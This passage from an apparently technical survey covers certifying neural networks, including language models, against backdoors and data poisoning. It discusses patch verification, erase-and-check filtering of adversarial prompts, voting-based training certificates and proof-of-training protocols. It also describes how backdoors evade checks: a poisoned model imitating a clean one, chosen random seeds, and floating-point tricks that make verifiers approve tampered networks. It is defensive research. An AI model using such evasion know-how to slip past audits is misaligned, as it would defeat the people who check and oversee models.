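One of the networks trained on clean data had three hidden layers of ten neurons. Pham and Sun's method found a patch that made this network classify at least 80% of images as the digit 2, and another that did the same for the digit 5. VPN similarly found a patch that worked on 57.3% of images in one clean network and 68.2% in another.

Pham and Sun suggest that these patches are *universal adversarial perturbations*, single changes that fool a network on most inputs even though nobody tampered with its training. The specification describes only what the network does, so the method cannot distinguish them from planted triggers.

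An "unsafe" result therefore does not prove tampering, and a developer accused on that basis could be innocent. A "safe" result does not rule out tampering either, because the network may contain a backdoor with a larger patch or a lower success rate than the verifier checked for. The origin of a trigger hardly matters to a carmaker worried about stickers on stop signs, but it matters a great deal to a buyer deciding whether to trust a supplier, and a proof about the finished network cannot establish it.

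### Later certificates for images

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the patch with a faint change to the whole image. The change is the same for every image and moves each pixel by at most ε. The method bounds the network's scores as linear functions of this change, then uses mixed-integer programming to find the change that would cause the most errors according to those bounds. The number of integer variables depends on the number of images and classes and does not grow with the size of the network.

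The result is a minimum accuracy that holds under any such change. For a digit classifier with ε = 6/255, the method certified 78.7% on samples of 100 images. Ordinary robustness proofs, which allow a different change for each image, gave 69.0%. Zeng and colleagues also proved that this minimum extends to the whole population of images if one subtracts a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. At 90% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 points for 1,000. With 1,000 images, they certified an accuracy of at least 84.73%.

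These guarantees disappear quickly as ε grows. On colour photographs, the certified accuracy of the larger of two networks fell to zero at ε = 3/255. For a bright patch like the one in *BadNets*, ε has to cover the full range of pixel values, and at that ε the certified figures were the same for clean and tampered networks. The method therefore does not replace Pham and Sun's, which allows any pixel values within a small area.

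Other certificates also depend on the size of the trigger. *CBD* (2023) describes a detector that is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the trigger's size and robustness satisfy a stated inequality. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) describes how to train a network so that it is easier to certify against changes shared across inputs. According to *Cert-SSB* (2025), deterministic methods have difficulty with large networks, so certificates based on random noise are more practical. These certificates cover larger image collections, but they too apply only to triggers within a stated distance of the original input.

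### Certificates for text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a procedure with a guarantee against text that an attacker adds to a prompt. The procedure uses a filter, a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with up to d tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

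For the proof, suppose the filter flags a certain harmful request, and an attacker appends up to d tokens to disguise it. One of the erased versions is then the original request, which the filter flags, so the procedure rejects the prompt. The proof holds for any such tokens, however the attacker found them. It holds even if the filter has a backdoor that those tokens activate, because the filter also checks the request without them.

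With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified that the procedure detects 92% of the harmful prompts in their test collection. It labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly when they allowed for 20 appended tokens. A smaller filter trained for the task raised these figures to 100% and 98%.

The amount of computation depends heavily on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, checking for appended text takes 21 runs of the filter, and checking for a single block inserted anywhere takes about 2,000. If the attacker can scatter the tokens through the prompt, there are more than 5 × 10²⁰ versions to check, so the certificate is possible in theory but infeasible to compute.

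The guarantee also applies only to the filtering procedure, and would remain valid if someone replaced the language model behind the filter. It therefore does not show that the model has no backdoor. A backdoor that activates on an innocent request would get through the filter. The DeepSeek prompts about an industrial control system in Tibet, for example, contain nothing harmful to detect, even after words are erased. The guarantee does not cover rewording either, because the proof needs the original request to appear intact among the erased versions.

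Pham and Sun left text classifiers to future work. Adapting their method directly to a language model would require treating the trigger's tokens as unknowns and following them through a transformer. Verifiers can so far do this only for small transformers.

### Does the auditor have to guess the trigger?

The main objection to all these certificates is that an attacker can choose a trigger the specification does not describe. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes this argument about robustness certificates, which can cover triggers that act like universal perturbations but not those that are physical objects or semantic features of a scene. The strength of the objection depends on the kind of trigger.

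Some variations only require a different choice of images. The *BadNets* trigger turned stop signs into speed-limit signs, and a trigger that affects one class out of ten has a success rate of only about 10% across all images, so a certificate with θ = 0.9 would not rule it out. Pham and Sun's remedy is to run the method on images of one class at a time, which means checking 90 pairs of original and target class if there are ten classes.

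A trigger of unknown shape is harder to handle. Pham and Sun suggest using a square large enough to cover any shape the attacker chose. But their constraints require each pixel in the square to have the same value in every image, while a cross-shaped trigger leaves the corners of the square unchanged, and these differ between images. A proof about full squares therefore does not strictly apply to a cross inside one, unless the corners are the same in every image, as in the black margins of many digit images.

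A trigger that depends on the input has to be described by a function g, which turns an image x into g(x), instead of by a fixed patch. Pham and Sun can handle some simple functions. If an attacker blends a pattern s into the image with known strength a, the altered image is (1 − a)x + as, which is linear in the unknown s. A tint over the whole picture, like those in the IARPA programme, could be written as a multiplier and an offset for each of the three colours, which gives only six unknowns. However, such triggers change every pixel, and Pham and Sun expect the bounds to be too loose for a definite answer. Reflections are harder still, because the specification would have to state where in the scene the reflection appears.

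If g can be any small change, chosen separately for each image, many ordinary networks would fail the specification, so it no longer describes backdoors. Pham and Sun conclude that the absence of input-specific triggers in general has no clear definition yet.

The objection is strongest for triggers based on meaning. An attacker who uses a political topic or an unusual type of car as the trigger adds no pattern to the input, and instead waits for or chooses inputs with that feature. A specification would need a formula that covers every image of such a car or every text on the topic, and nobody has one. A limit on the size of the change can't replace that formula, because a small change can also alter what an input means. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives the example of a horizontal line added at the top of a handwritten 1, which should change the network's answer.

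Even so, a narrow proof can rule out triggers that a search cannot, because Pham and Sun's proofs cover every pattern at every position, including ones that no attacker has thought of yet. The auditor also does not always have to guess the patch's size and position. In a factory where a fixed camera reads labels and outsiders can tamper only with a small area of each label, the setting determines both. But a note on a stop sign appears at a different place, size and angle in every photograph, and a proof for one fixed position does not cover those variations.

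## Can the training process be certified instead of the finished network?

Some training methods let a developer guarantee that a small number of *poisoned* records (training examples that an attacker has added, removed or altered) cannot change the system's answer to a given input, whatever trigger the attacker chose. This guarantee requires only a limit on how much of the training data the attacker has changed, whereas a proof about a finished network requires a description of the trigger.

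### Letting many models vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided the training data into separate parts, trained one model on each part, and used the class with the most votes from the models as the system's answer. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only the record's own content (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so adding or removing one record leaves the others where they were and affects only one model.

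Suppose that 100 models vote on a photograph, with 70 votes for "stop sign", 20 for "speed limit" and 10 for other signs. In the worst case, a poisoned record moves one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which makes the count 69 to 21 and reduces the lead from 50 to 48. After 24 such records the count is 46 to 44, and after 25 it is a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of whichever class comes first in a fixed list, so the answer survives 25 poisoned records if "stop sign" comes first and 24 if it does not. In general:

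changes survived = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the vote counts for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different part. A certificate of 25 therefore covers 25 added records but only 12 altered ones.

The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned record gives the attacker full control of any model trained on it. It also assumes that the same data always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the records and fixed the random numbers used in training. The certificate does not cover an attacker who can choose those numbers, which might let them influence every model at once.

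Each certificate applies to one input, which may itself contain a trigger. If a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square gets 70 votes to 20, and the attacker made at most 24 changes to the data, models trained on the untouched data would have given the same answer. A backdoor that relies on 24 records can change the winner only if the new winner leads by 48 votes or fewer, so the system can flag close votes as uncertified.

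However, the comparison is with honest training, and an honestly trained system can also be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the necessary assumption that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The patches that Pham and Sun found in clean digit classifiers violate this assumption because they work as triggers without any poisoning.

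The method's main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model sees only a fraction of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of changes for which half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Training data | Models | Images per model (average) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
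| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

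A vote among k models can tolerate at most k/2 changes, so large certificates need many models. Using many models works for digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. For photographs, going from 50 models to 250 reduces both the accuracy and the certificate, because poorly trained models disagree with one another. Even the 70% accuracy is far below the roughly 94% that ordinary networks reached on the same photographs in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025). The certificates in the table are for ordinary test images, and votes on images with a trigger could be closer.

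Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89% accuracy and withstood 392 changed labels.

There may be no general method much better than partition aggregation. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), it comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

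### Adding noise to the training data

*Randomised smoothing* takes a majority vote over predictions from many noisy versions of the same data, so that a small change by an attacker has little effect on the result. Researchers first used it to protect finished classifiers against altered inputs. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends it to training by treating everything from the training data to the final prediction as one function, and adding noise to both the training data and the test input. In experiments on a subset of the digit images, the method could certify robustness to backdoor attacks, but its effectiveness was limited.

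Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed the idea further. They made up to 1,000 noisy copies of the training set, trained a model on each and combined the predictions. If δᵢ is the pattern that the attacker adds to the i-th of r poisoned images, the guarantee holds when:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R

Here ‖δᵢ‖ is the size of the pattern, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The radius R depends on the amount of noise and on how clearly the models favour one answer. When the condition holds, then with high probability the prediction is the same as if the training images had contained no pattern.

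Partition aggregation limits the number of poisoned records but not their content, while this condition limits the total size of the changes. The patterns in the experiments had a size of 0.1, equivalent to changing a single grey pixel by one tenth of its range. A white three-by-three-pixel patch on a black background has a size of 3 on one image alone.

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than four percentage points. Among images with a trigger, Weber and colleagues counted only those that had fooled an ordinary backdoored network. Their method gave a certified correct answer for about 24% of these images on digits and CIFAR-10, and for 9% to 16% on a set of larger photographs. It classified about 40% of the digits correctly when answers without a certificate were included. Most of these images had no guarantee, even though the trigger patterns were tiny and the method had to train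 hundreds of models, each on a full copy of the data.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the two approaches, using partition aggregation for the training data and noise for the test input. It derives a single certificate against an attacker who changes both. The experiments again used digits and CIFAR-10.

### Certificates for generated text

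*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition aggregation to generated text, where changing an early token can change everything after it. The paper distinguishes *stability*, which means that poisoned records cannot change the output, from *validity*, which means that they cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often the more useful guarantee because many changes in wording are harmless.

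Targeted Partition Aggregation calculates how many poisoned records an attacker needs to make a chosen token win. Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, and 50 choose "I", 45 choose "Sorry" and 5 choose "Sure". Three poisoned records could make "Sorry" win, so the stability certificate is only 2. But for "Sure" to win, the attacker must take votes from both leading words. After 28 records, "Sure" has 33 votes and the other two share 67, so one of them has at least 34. The attacker needs a 29th record, so the certificate against "Sure" is 28.

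For a longer text, the models vote on each token in turn, and the certificate for the whole text is only as strong as the weakest one for any token. They can also vote on whole phrases, which takes fewer rounds, but the vote splits when models word the same idea differently.

Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment tested an assistant that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a language model with about a billion weights and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to produce a different valid tool call. The maximum with 500 copies is 250, so the copies agreed almost unanimously.

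The system chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The certificate does not guarantee that the original choice was right. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

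The guarantees were weaker for free text. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies each of three models with one to four billion weights, dividing a set of human preference judgements among the copies. Plain voting certified that the first token would stay the same for 86% to 95% of prompts with one poisoned record, but only 10% to 46% with nine. Certificates that poisoning could not produce a specific harmful first token covered at least 95% of prompts with five poisoned records and 26% to 55% with nine.

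### Comparing certificates with a real attack

Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents at every model size they tested, and failed with 100. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples determined the attack's success, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

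Under the voting rule, an answer needs a lead of about 500 votes to survive 250 added documents. The developer therefore needs at least 500 separately trained models, and with only 500, all of them have to agree. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights and was pretrained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per weight. Dividing that text among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens, which at the same ratio is enough for a model of only 26 million weights. A vote among models this small would be a poor substitute for the large model.

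The tool-calling certificates come close to 250 records, but they cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model would be in every voting copy.

The certificates are probably very pessimistic. They assume that one record is enough to control a model, but 100 documents were too few to control any model that Souly and colleagues pretrained. If each of the 500 small models also needed more than 100, an attacker would have to place more than 25,000 documents to control half of the votes. This is a guess, because the study tested no model with fewer than 600 million weights.

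Ghitu and Wicker's results suggest the same thing. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than a vote among 20 models can be certified to withstand. They measured the attack's success as the increase in mentions of a chosen topic after a trigger phrase. In the case where a single model was most vulnerable, this fell from 48.9% with the single model to 5.7% with the vote. However, each voting model was trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so weaker training may explain part of the drop.

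### Checking that the trainer followed the recipe

These certificates hold only if the trainer really divided the data or added the noise. A customer who outsources the training needs evidence of that.

In *proof-of-learning*, the trainer keeps a record of the data, code, settings and checkpoints (intermediate versions of the weights). An auditor then repeats segments of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) write in *Pots* that repeating the training of a large language model is too expensive, and that the comparison can miss small changes to the weights, which may be enough to create a backdoor. The auditor also sees the complete training data, which a company may not want to reveal.

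Seddik and colleagues propose a cheaper protocol, *Proof-of-Training-Steps*, that checks individual steps during training:

1. The trainer updates the model on one batch of data and gives the auditor the new weights, the batch and all the settings, including the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.
2. The auditor starts from the previous checkpoint and repeats the update for the last layer or last few layers only.
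3. The auditor rejects the step if the resulting weights differ from the trainer's by more than honest runs normally do.

Checking a training step was up to three times faster than running it. In three of the four small language models tested, checking the last layer alone revealed undeclared poison when it made up 10% of a batch. In the fourth, Llama 3.2-1B, this check gave a clear signal only when poison made up 50% of the batch, although checking a few more layers helped. Llama 3.2-1B was also the model most vulnerable to an attack that made it refuse legitimate requests. After a single update with 10% poison, the attack succeeded 56% of the time.

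The protocol requires the trainer and the auditor to use identical hardware. Seddik and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning, with models of at most 1.5 billion weights. It is unknown whether the check would detect one undeclared document in a large pretraining batch.

A *zero-knowledge proof of training* would let anyone check how a network was trained without seeing the data or the weights. The trainer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, then produces a proof that the stated procedure turns exactly those data into the delivered weights. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself, so the method is currently impractical for large models.

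Even a perfect proof of training does not rule out poison in the declared data. If an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents on the public web and the trainer honestly declares a data set that includes them, every training step still passes verification. Keeping the data secret makes this worse, because nobody outside the company can search it for poison. A trainer can also pass verification by trying many random seeds and truthfully declaring one that serves an attack. In some theoretical constructions, tampering with the randomness is enough on its own to plant a backdoor. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the seed after the trainer has committed to the data.

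### Comparing a provider's model with reference models

Berta and colleagues studied a way to test a company that trains models for customers. The test doesn't require watching the training. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer, sends the company a data set and a training recipe, and examines the model it gets back. The company may have added a *semantic backdoor*, whose trigger is the meaning of the input. For example, the company might add pictures of fruit labelled as horses to the training data.

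The authority first trains its own reference models, 14 clean ones and 14 with various semantic backdoors. It measures how much the company's model differs from each clean reference in its outputs on a fixed set of images, and takes the median. If this value exceeds a threshold, the authority classifies the model as poisoned. It sets the threshold to separate its own clean and poisoned models as well as possible, using the score:

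J = (share of poisoned models caught) + (share of clean models passed) − 1

Guessing gives a J of about 0, and a perfect test gives 1. On CIFAR-10, the method scored 0.86, with 26 correct verdicts on 28 models. It scored 1.00 when the recipe required *adversarial training*, in which the model also learns from images slightly altered to fool it. But with only 28 models, a perfect score is still consistent with a true J of 0.80. A detector that looks for small trigger patches did no better than guessing on the adversarially trained models.

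A company that knows the method can train its poisoned model to imitate a clean one. Berta and colleagues tested a mixture of ordinary and imitating backdoors on another set of photographs. J fell to 0.48 with ordinary test images and was 0.72 with images that the authority generated from the suspect model. At 0.72, the authority would misjudge seven of the 50 models in the test. A better imitation might escape detection more often, and Berta and colleagues do not claim to have found the best one.

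Training the reference models takes about 100 times the resources needed to train one model, but the authority can reuse the models as long as the test task stays secret. The company does not have to reveal its other customers' data. However, the method cannot examine a model trained on the company's private data, because the authority could not train matching reference models. The method would also miss poisoned data in the authority's data set, because the reference models would be trained on it too.

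Randomness also limits the comparison, because the authority has to accept the differences that arise between honest runs. A backdoor that changes the outputs no more than those differences do would pass. A failed test does not prove sabotage, because a company that cut the training short to save money could also fail. A company that recognises the test can train that model honestly, so a pass does not certify the models it sells to others.

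### Who can use these guarantees?

A developer who controls the training can use partition aggregation, for example to fine-tune a trusted pretrained model on data from outside contractors. The certificate protects against outsiders who slip a limited number of records into the data. It does not protect customers against the developer, who could plant the same backdoor in all 100 models and obtain a unanimous vote.

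A buyer who holds only the weights cannot use any of these guarantees. Nobody can tell from the weights of 100 models whether they were trained on separate data, or repeat a training step without the data and checkpoints. For example, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 but not its training data. A carmaker that wants such evidence for its sign classifier has to arrange it before training begins, either by running the training itself or by requiring in the contract that an auditor have access to the data and checkpoints.

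## When does a valid proof fail to hold for the system that runs?

A verifier usually proves a statement about a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network is a program running on a particular chip. The program can give a different answer from the function for the same weights and input, because a chip keeps only a limited number of digits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) therefore treats one network as several functions, depending on whether the arithmetic is real, 32-bit floating-point or fixed-point.

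*Floating point* is the usual number format for neural networks. It stores a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and the chip rounds the result of every operation to fit. The order of operations then matters. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example of adding 10²⁰, 2,020 and −10²⁰ in the 64-bit format:

(10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ = 0
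(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 = 2020

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart. Adding 2,020 covers less than half that gap, so the chip rounds the sum back to 10²⁰, and subtracting 10²⁰ then leaves zero.

Every neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds of terms. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that ONNX, the file format that verifiers typically read, does not specify the order in which the terms are added. Software may split a sum across parallel processors, switch between algorithms for the same operation, or merge neighbouring layers to save time.

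A property that holds for a mathematical function can fail in the program that computes it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic as x grows. In 32-bit floating point, however, its output falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

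### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, including on systems where the order of operations varies from run to run.

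Szász and colleagues proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval bounds and their variants. A verifier that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up produces an interval that always contains the true value. If it computes the three-number sum as (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020, nothing needs rounding, and the interval runs from 2020 to 2020. That bound is exact for the real-number sum, but a program that starts by adding 2020 to one of the large terms outputs 0.

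If the order of the program's additions is known, a verifier can follow it step by step, and its rounded bounds then also contain the program's result. Otherwise, the bounds have to cover every possible order. There are 3 ways to add three numbers in pairs and more than 34 million ways to add ten.

Rounding also makes exact verification harder. Branch and bound relies on a ReLU network being linear once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, but rounding turns each addition and multiplication into a step function with tiny steps. Zombori and colleagues argue that a mathematically strict verifier must also model these steps, and Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation.

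A cheaper option is a single error bound that holds for every order. For n numbers:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻⁵³ in the 64-bit format. For the three numbers above, the bound is about 44,000, which covers both results but is too loose for a verifier to prove that the sum is positive. The bound is much tighter for terms of ordinary size.

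### Networks that verifiers wrongly approve

Zombori and colleagues showed that a complete verifier can approve a network that behaves differently when run. They tested MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, and it gave the wrong answer on every variant of their simplest network with each of three underlying solvers. They also showed that a digit classifier could contain a backdoor and still get the same verification results as the original classifier. A very small change to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible.

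Szász and colleagues extended the result to several well-known verifiers and to networks whose behaviour depends on the deployment environment, such as the order or precision of its arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed at least one such network. Testing might miss the hidden behaviour too, because the trigger is in the environment rather than the input, so a tester whose computer differs from the one that runs the deployed network may never see it.

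Rounding is a much smaller problem in networks that nobody designed to exploit it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has been formally proven correct. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search found none for test images at the distances researchers normally certify, such as 0.3 for digits.

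When Murray assumed that an attacker controlled the weights, the same search refuted 24 certificates for digits (0.25% of those issued), 204 for pictures of clothing (2.5%) and 370 for colour photographs (7.9%). It may have missed others. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original. Buyers can therefore mostly ignore rounding if they trust the supplier, but those who want a certificate against backdoors are usually worried that the supplier is dishonest.

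### Making the proof match the program

One solution is to include rounding in the proof. Murray starts from a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much the margin between two classes can change per unit of distance in real arithmetic. His method certifies an input x at distance ε if, for every competing class:

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here m is the margin the program computes at x. E₁ bounds the rounding error in m, and E₂ bounds the rounding error at any other input within distance ε. Both bounds are necessary because the argument goes from the program to real arithmetic at x, then from real arithmetic back to the program at the other input.

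The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. On five of six models in 32-bit arithmetic, it reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On colour photographs the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, although extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing, which is a serious limit because Manino and colleagues note that specialised AI chips may favour 16-bit and even 8-bit formats. The proof also assumes standard rounding after each operation, so it does not cover merged operations or routines written for particular hardware.

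A developer can instead fix the order and precision of the arithmetic. *TAO* (2025) mentions libraries that make results reproducible, but they slow computation considerably and require considerable engineering work. The customer also has to make sure that the deployed system uses the agreed settings because, as Zombori and colleagues point out, whoever submits a network for verification may also control how it runs.

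Integer networks avoid much of the problem, since integer addition gives the same result in any order if no total exceeds the format's range. Cordeiro and colleagues regard integer networks as a partial remedy, because verifying them requires different methods from those in mainstream tools. For networks with few inputs, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding each input to a limited set of values and running the deployed program on every combination. With five inputs and 20 values each, that takes 3.2 million runs. Images have far too many combinations for this approach.

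Proof-producing verifiers address errors in the verifier. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), rounding can make a verifier wrongly report that a network is safe, so the verifier should also output a proof that a simpler program can check. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rebuilt such a checker in Imandra, a language that let them prove the checker correct. A proof that passes this check establishes that the reasoning about the mathematical network is right, but the deployed program may still compute something else.

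The most direct solution is to verify the deployed code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks with known answers, including networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the tasks and incorrect ones on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The tasks were in C source code, which a compiler must still translate into the binary that runs.

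### Changes between assessment and deployment

A certificate applies to particular weights, a particular way of computing with them and a stated set of inputs. Developers often change all three after an assessment. *Quantisation* stores the weights with fewer digits, and compilation translates the network into code for a particular chip. Fine-tuning trains the weights further, while an *adapter* adds a small set of weights to the existing model. A *system prompt* puts the developer's standing instructions before the user's text. Tools let a model run searches or other programs, and *retrieval* adds documents to the prompt.

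| Change | What it alters | Does the original certificate still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Weights and arithmetic | Only if the certified margin is larger than the possible change |
| Compilation | Order and grouping of operations | Only if the proof covers the compiled program's rounding |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | No, the new weights need a new proof |
| Adapter | Weights in use | No, each combination needs its own proof |
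| System prompt | Part of the input | Only if the stated inputs include the new prompt |
| Tools | Part of the input, and the effects of the output | Only if the stated inputs include every tool result, and never for the tools' own actions |
| Retrieval | Part of the input | Only if the stated inputs include every document it can add |

*Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) describes how to calculate a limit ρ on how much a quantised network's outputs can differ from the original's over a set of inputs. If no class score can change by more than ρ, the margin between two classes can shrink by at most 2ρ. A robustness proof with a margin above 2ρ therefore still holds for the quantised network, ignoring any further rounding when it runs.

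Converting a network for a verifier can also introduce errors. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, warn that some export tools record only the operations in one run, so the verifier never analyses any branch the run did not take. TorchLean reduces the problem by using one formal definition of the network for both execution and proof. Its fast GPU routines remain outside the proof, and the paper labels them as unverified.

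Adapters increase the number of models that need to be verified. If customers can freely combine ten adapters, the provider offers 1,024 different models, and proofs for the base model and for each adapter on its own do not cover the combinations.

Adding a system prompt doesn't change the weights, so a proof that covers every possible input would still hold. No such proof exists for a large language model, and a proof that covers fewer inputs can quickly stop applying. For example, if the system prompt contains today's date, a certificate for yesterday's prompt does not rule out a backdoor triggered by today's date.

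Retrieval and tools are harder to cover because outsiders may have written the text they return, and because tools also have side effects, such as deleting a file. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about a whole system into three parts. A certificate for the model supplies only the first, that the network meets its specification. The other two are that the network still behaves as required with the software that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs, and that the larger program is then safe.

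Retrieved text may also bypass other safeguards. For example, the erase-and-check guarantee of Kumar and colleagues covers only text that passes through the filter.

### Hashes and signed weights

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same one. If an auditor publishes the hash of the weights they assessed, a carmaker can compare it with the hash of its own copy to detect any substitution, fine-tuning or quantisation. A *digital signature* on the hash also shows who vouches for it.

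A hash of the weights is not evidence about the model's behaviour, since a network with a backdoor also has a hash. Two systems with identical weights can also differ in their compiled code, system prompt and tools. An auditor can hash those files too, but cannot yet hash a web page that the model will retrieve next month.

Someone who uses a model over the internet can't hash its file. *TAO* describes a protocol for checking that a remote provider ran the declared computation. The protocol allows for small numerical differences between chips, and if two parties disagree about a result, it narrows the dispute to one operation and checks that operation. This can show that the provider ran the declared model, but not whether that model has a backdoor.

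### A correct proof of an audit score

Zero-knowledge proofs can show how a network was trained without revealing the data. They can also show that a secret model reaches a certain accuracy on an auditor's test set, but that score can be misleading even when the proof is correct. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a dishonest provider could prove an accuracy of over 99% on the audit data with a model that scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

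Many existing schemes certify only the score on one fixed data set. The rule that 3,000 clean tests limit the failure rate to 0.1% assumes that nobody fitted the model to those tests. The rule holds if the provider commits to a model before the auditor draws new samples at random. Luck and colleagues propose stricter security definitions and a general protocol that provably meets them.

### Which of these gaps affect interpretability audits?

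Rounding should matter less to an interpretability audit of an ordinary model, because auditors look for patterns much larger than rounding errors. But a network that responds to its environment could behave normally on the auditor's computer. Auditors can reduce this risk by running the model on the same software and hardware as the deployed system, which requires no new mathematics.

Changes to the weights affect audits as much as proofs. A probe trained on one model's activations may give wrong readings after fine-tuning or with a new adapter, so the auditor must retest it. System prompts, tools and retrieved documents are easier to include in an audit than in a proof, because the auditor can examine the complete system without formally specifying its inputs. But the findings apply directly only to the prompts and documents the auditor tried, and a developer who knows these in advance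 could train the model to behave well on them.

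## Are there backdoors that no inspection can find?

In some kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find, if certain computations are as hard as cryptographers believe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could then charge applicants to learn which small change to their details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, would guarantee approval.

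Their definition compares two trainers. The honest trainer follows the agreed method. The dishonest one follows a different procedure, which produces a network and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change the network's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. An inspector receives a network from one of the two trainers and runs a test on it. The test's *advantage* measures how well it tells the two kinds of network apart:

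advantage = |P(test flags a backdoored network) − P(test flags an honest network)|

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and guessing has an advantage of 0. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the network. A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if every efficient test has an advantage very close to 0, and *statistically undetectable* if this is true even of tests with unlimited time.

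### What the proofs cover

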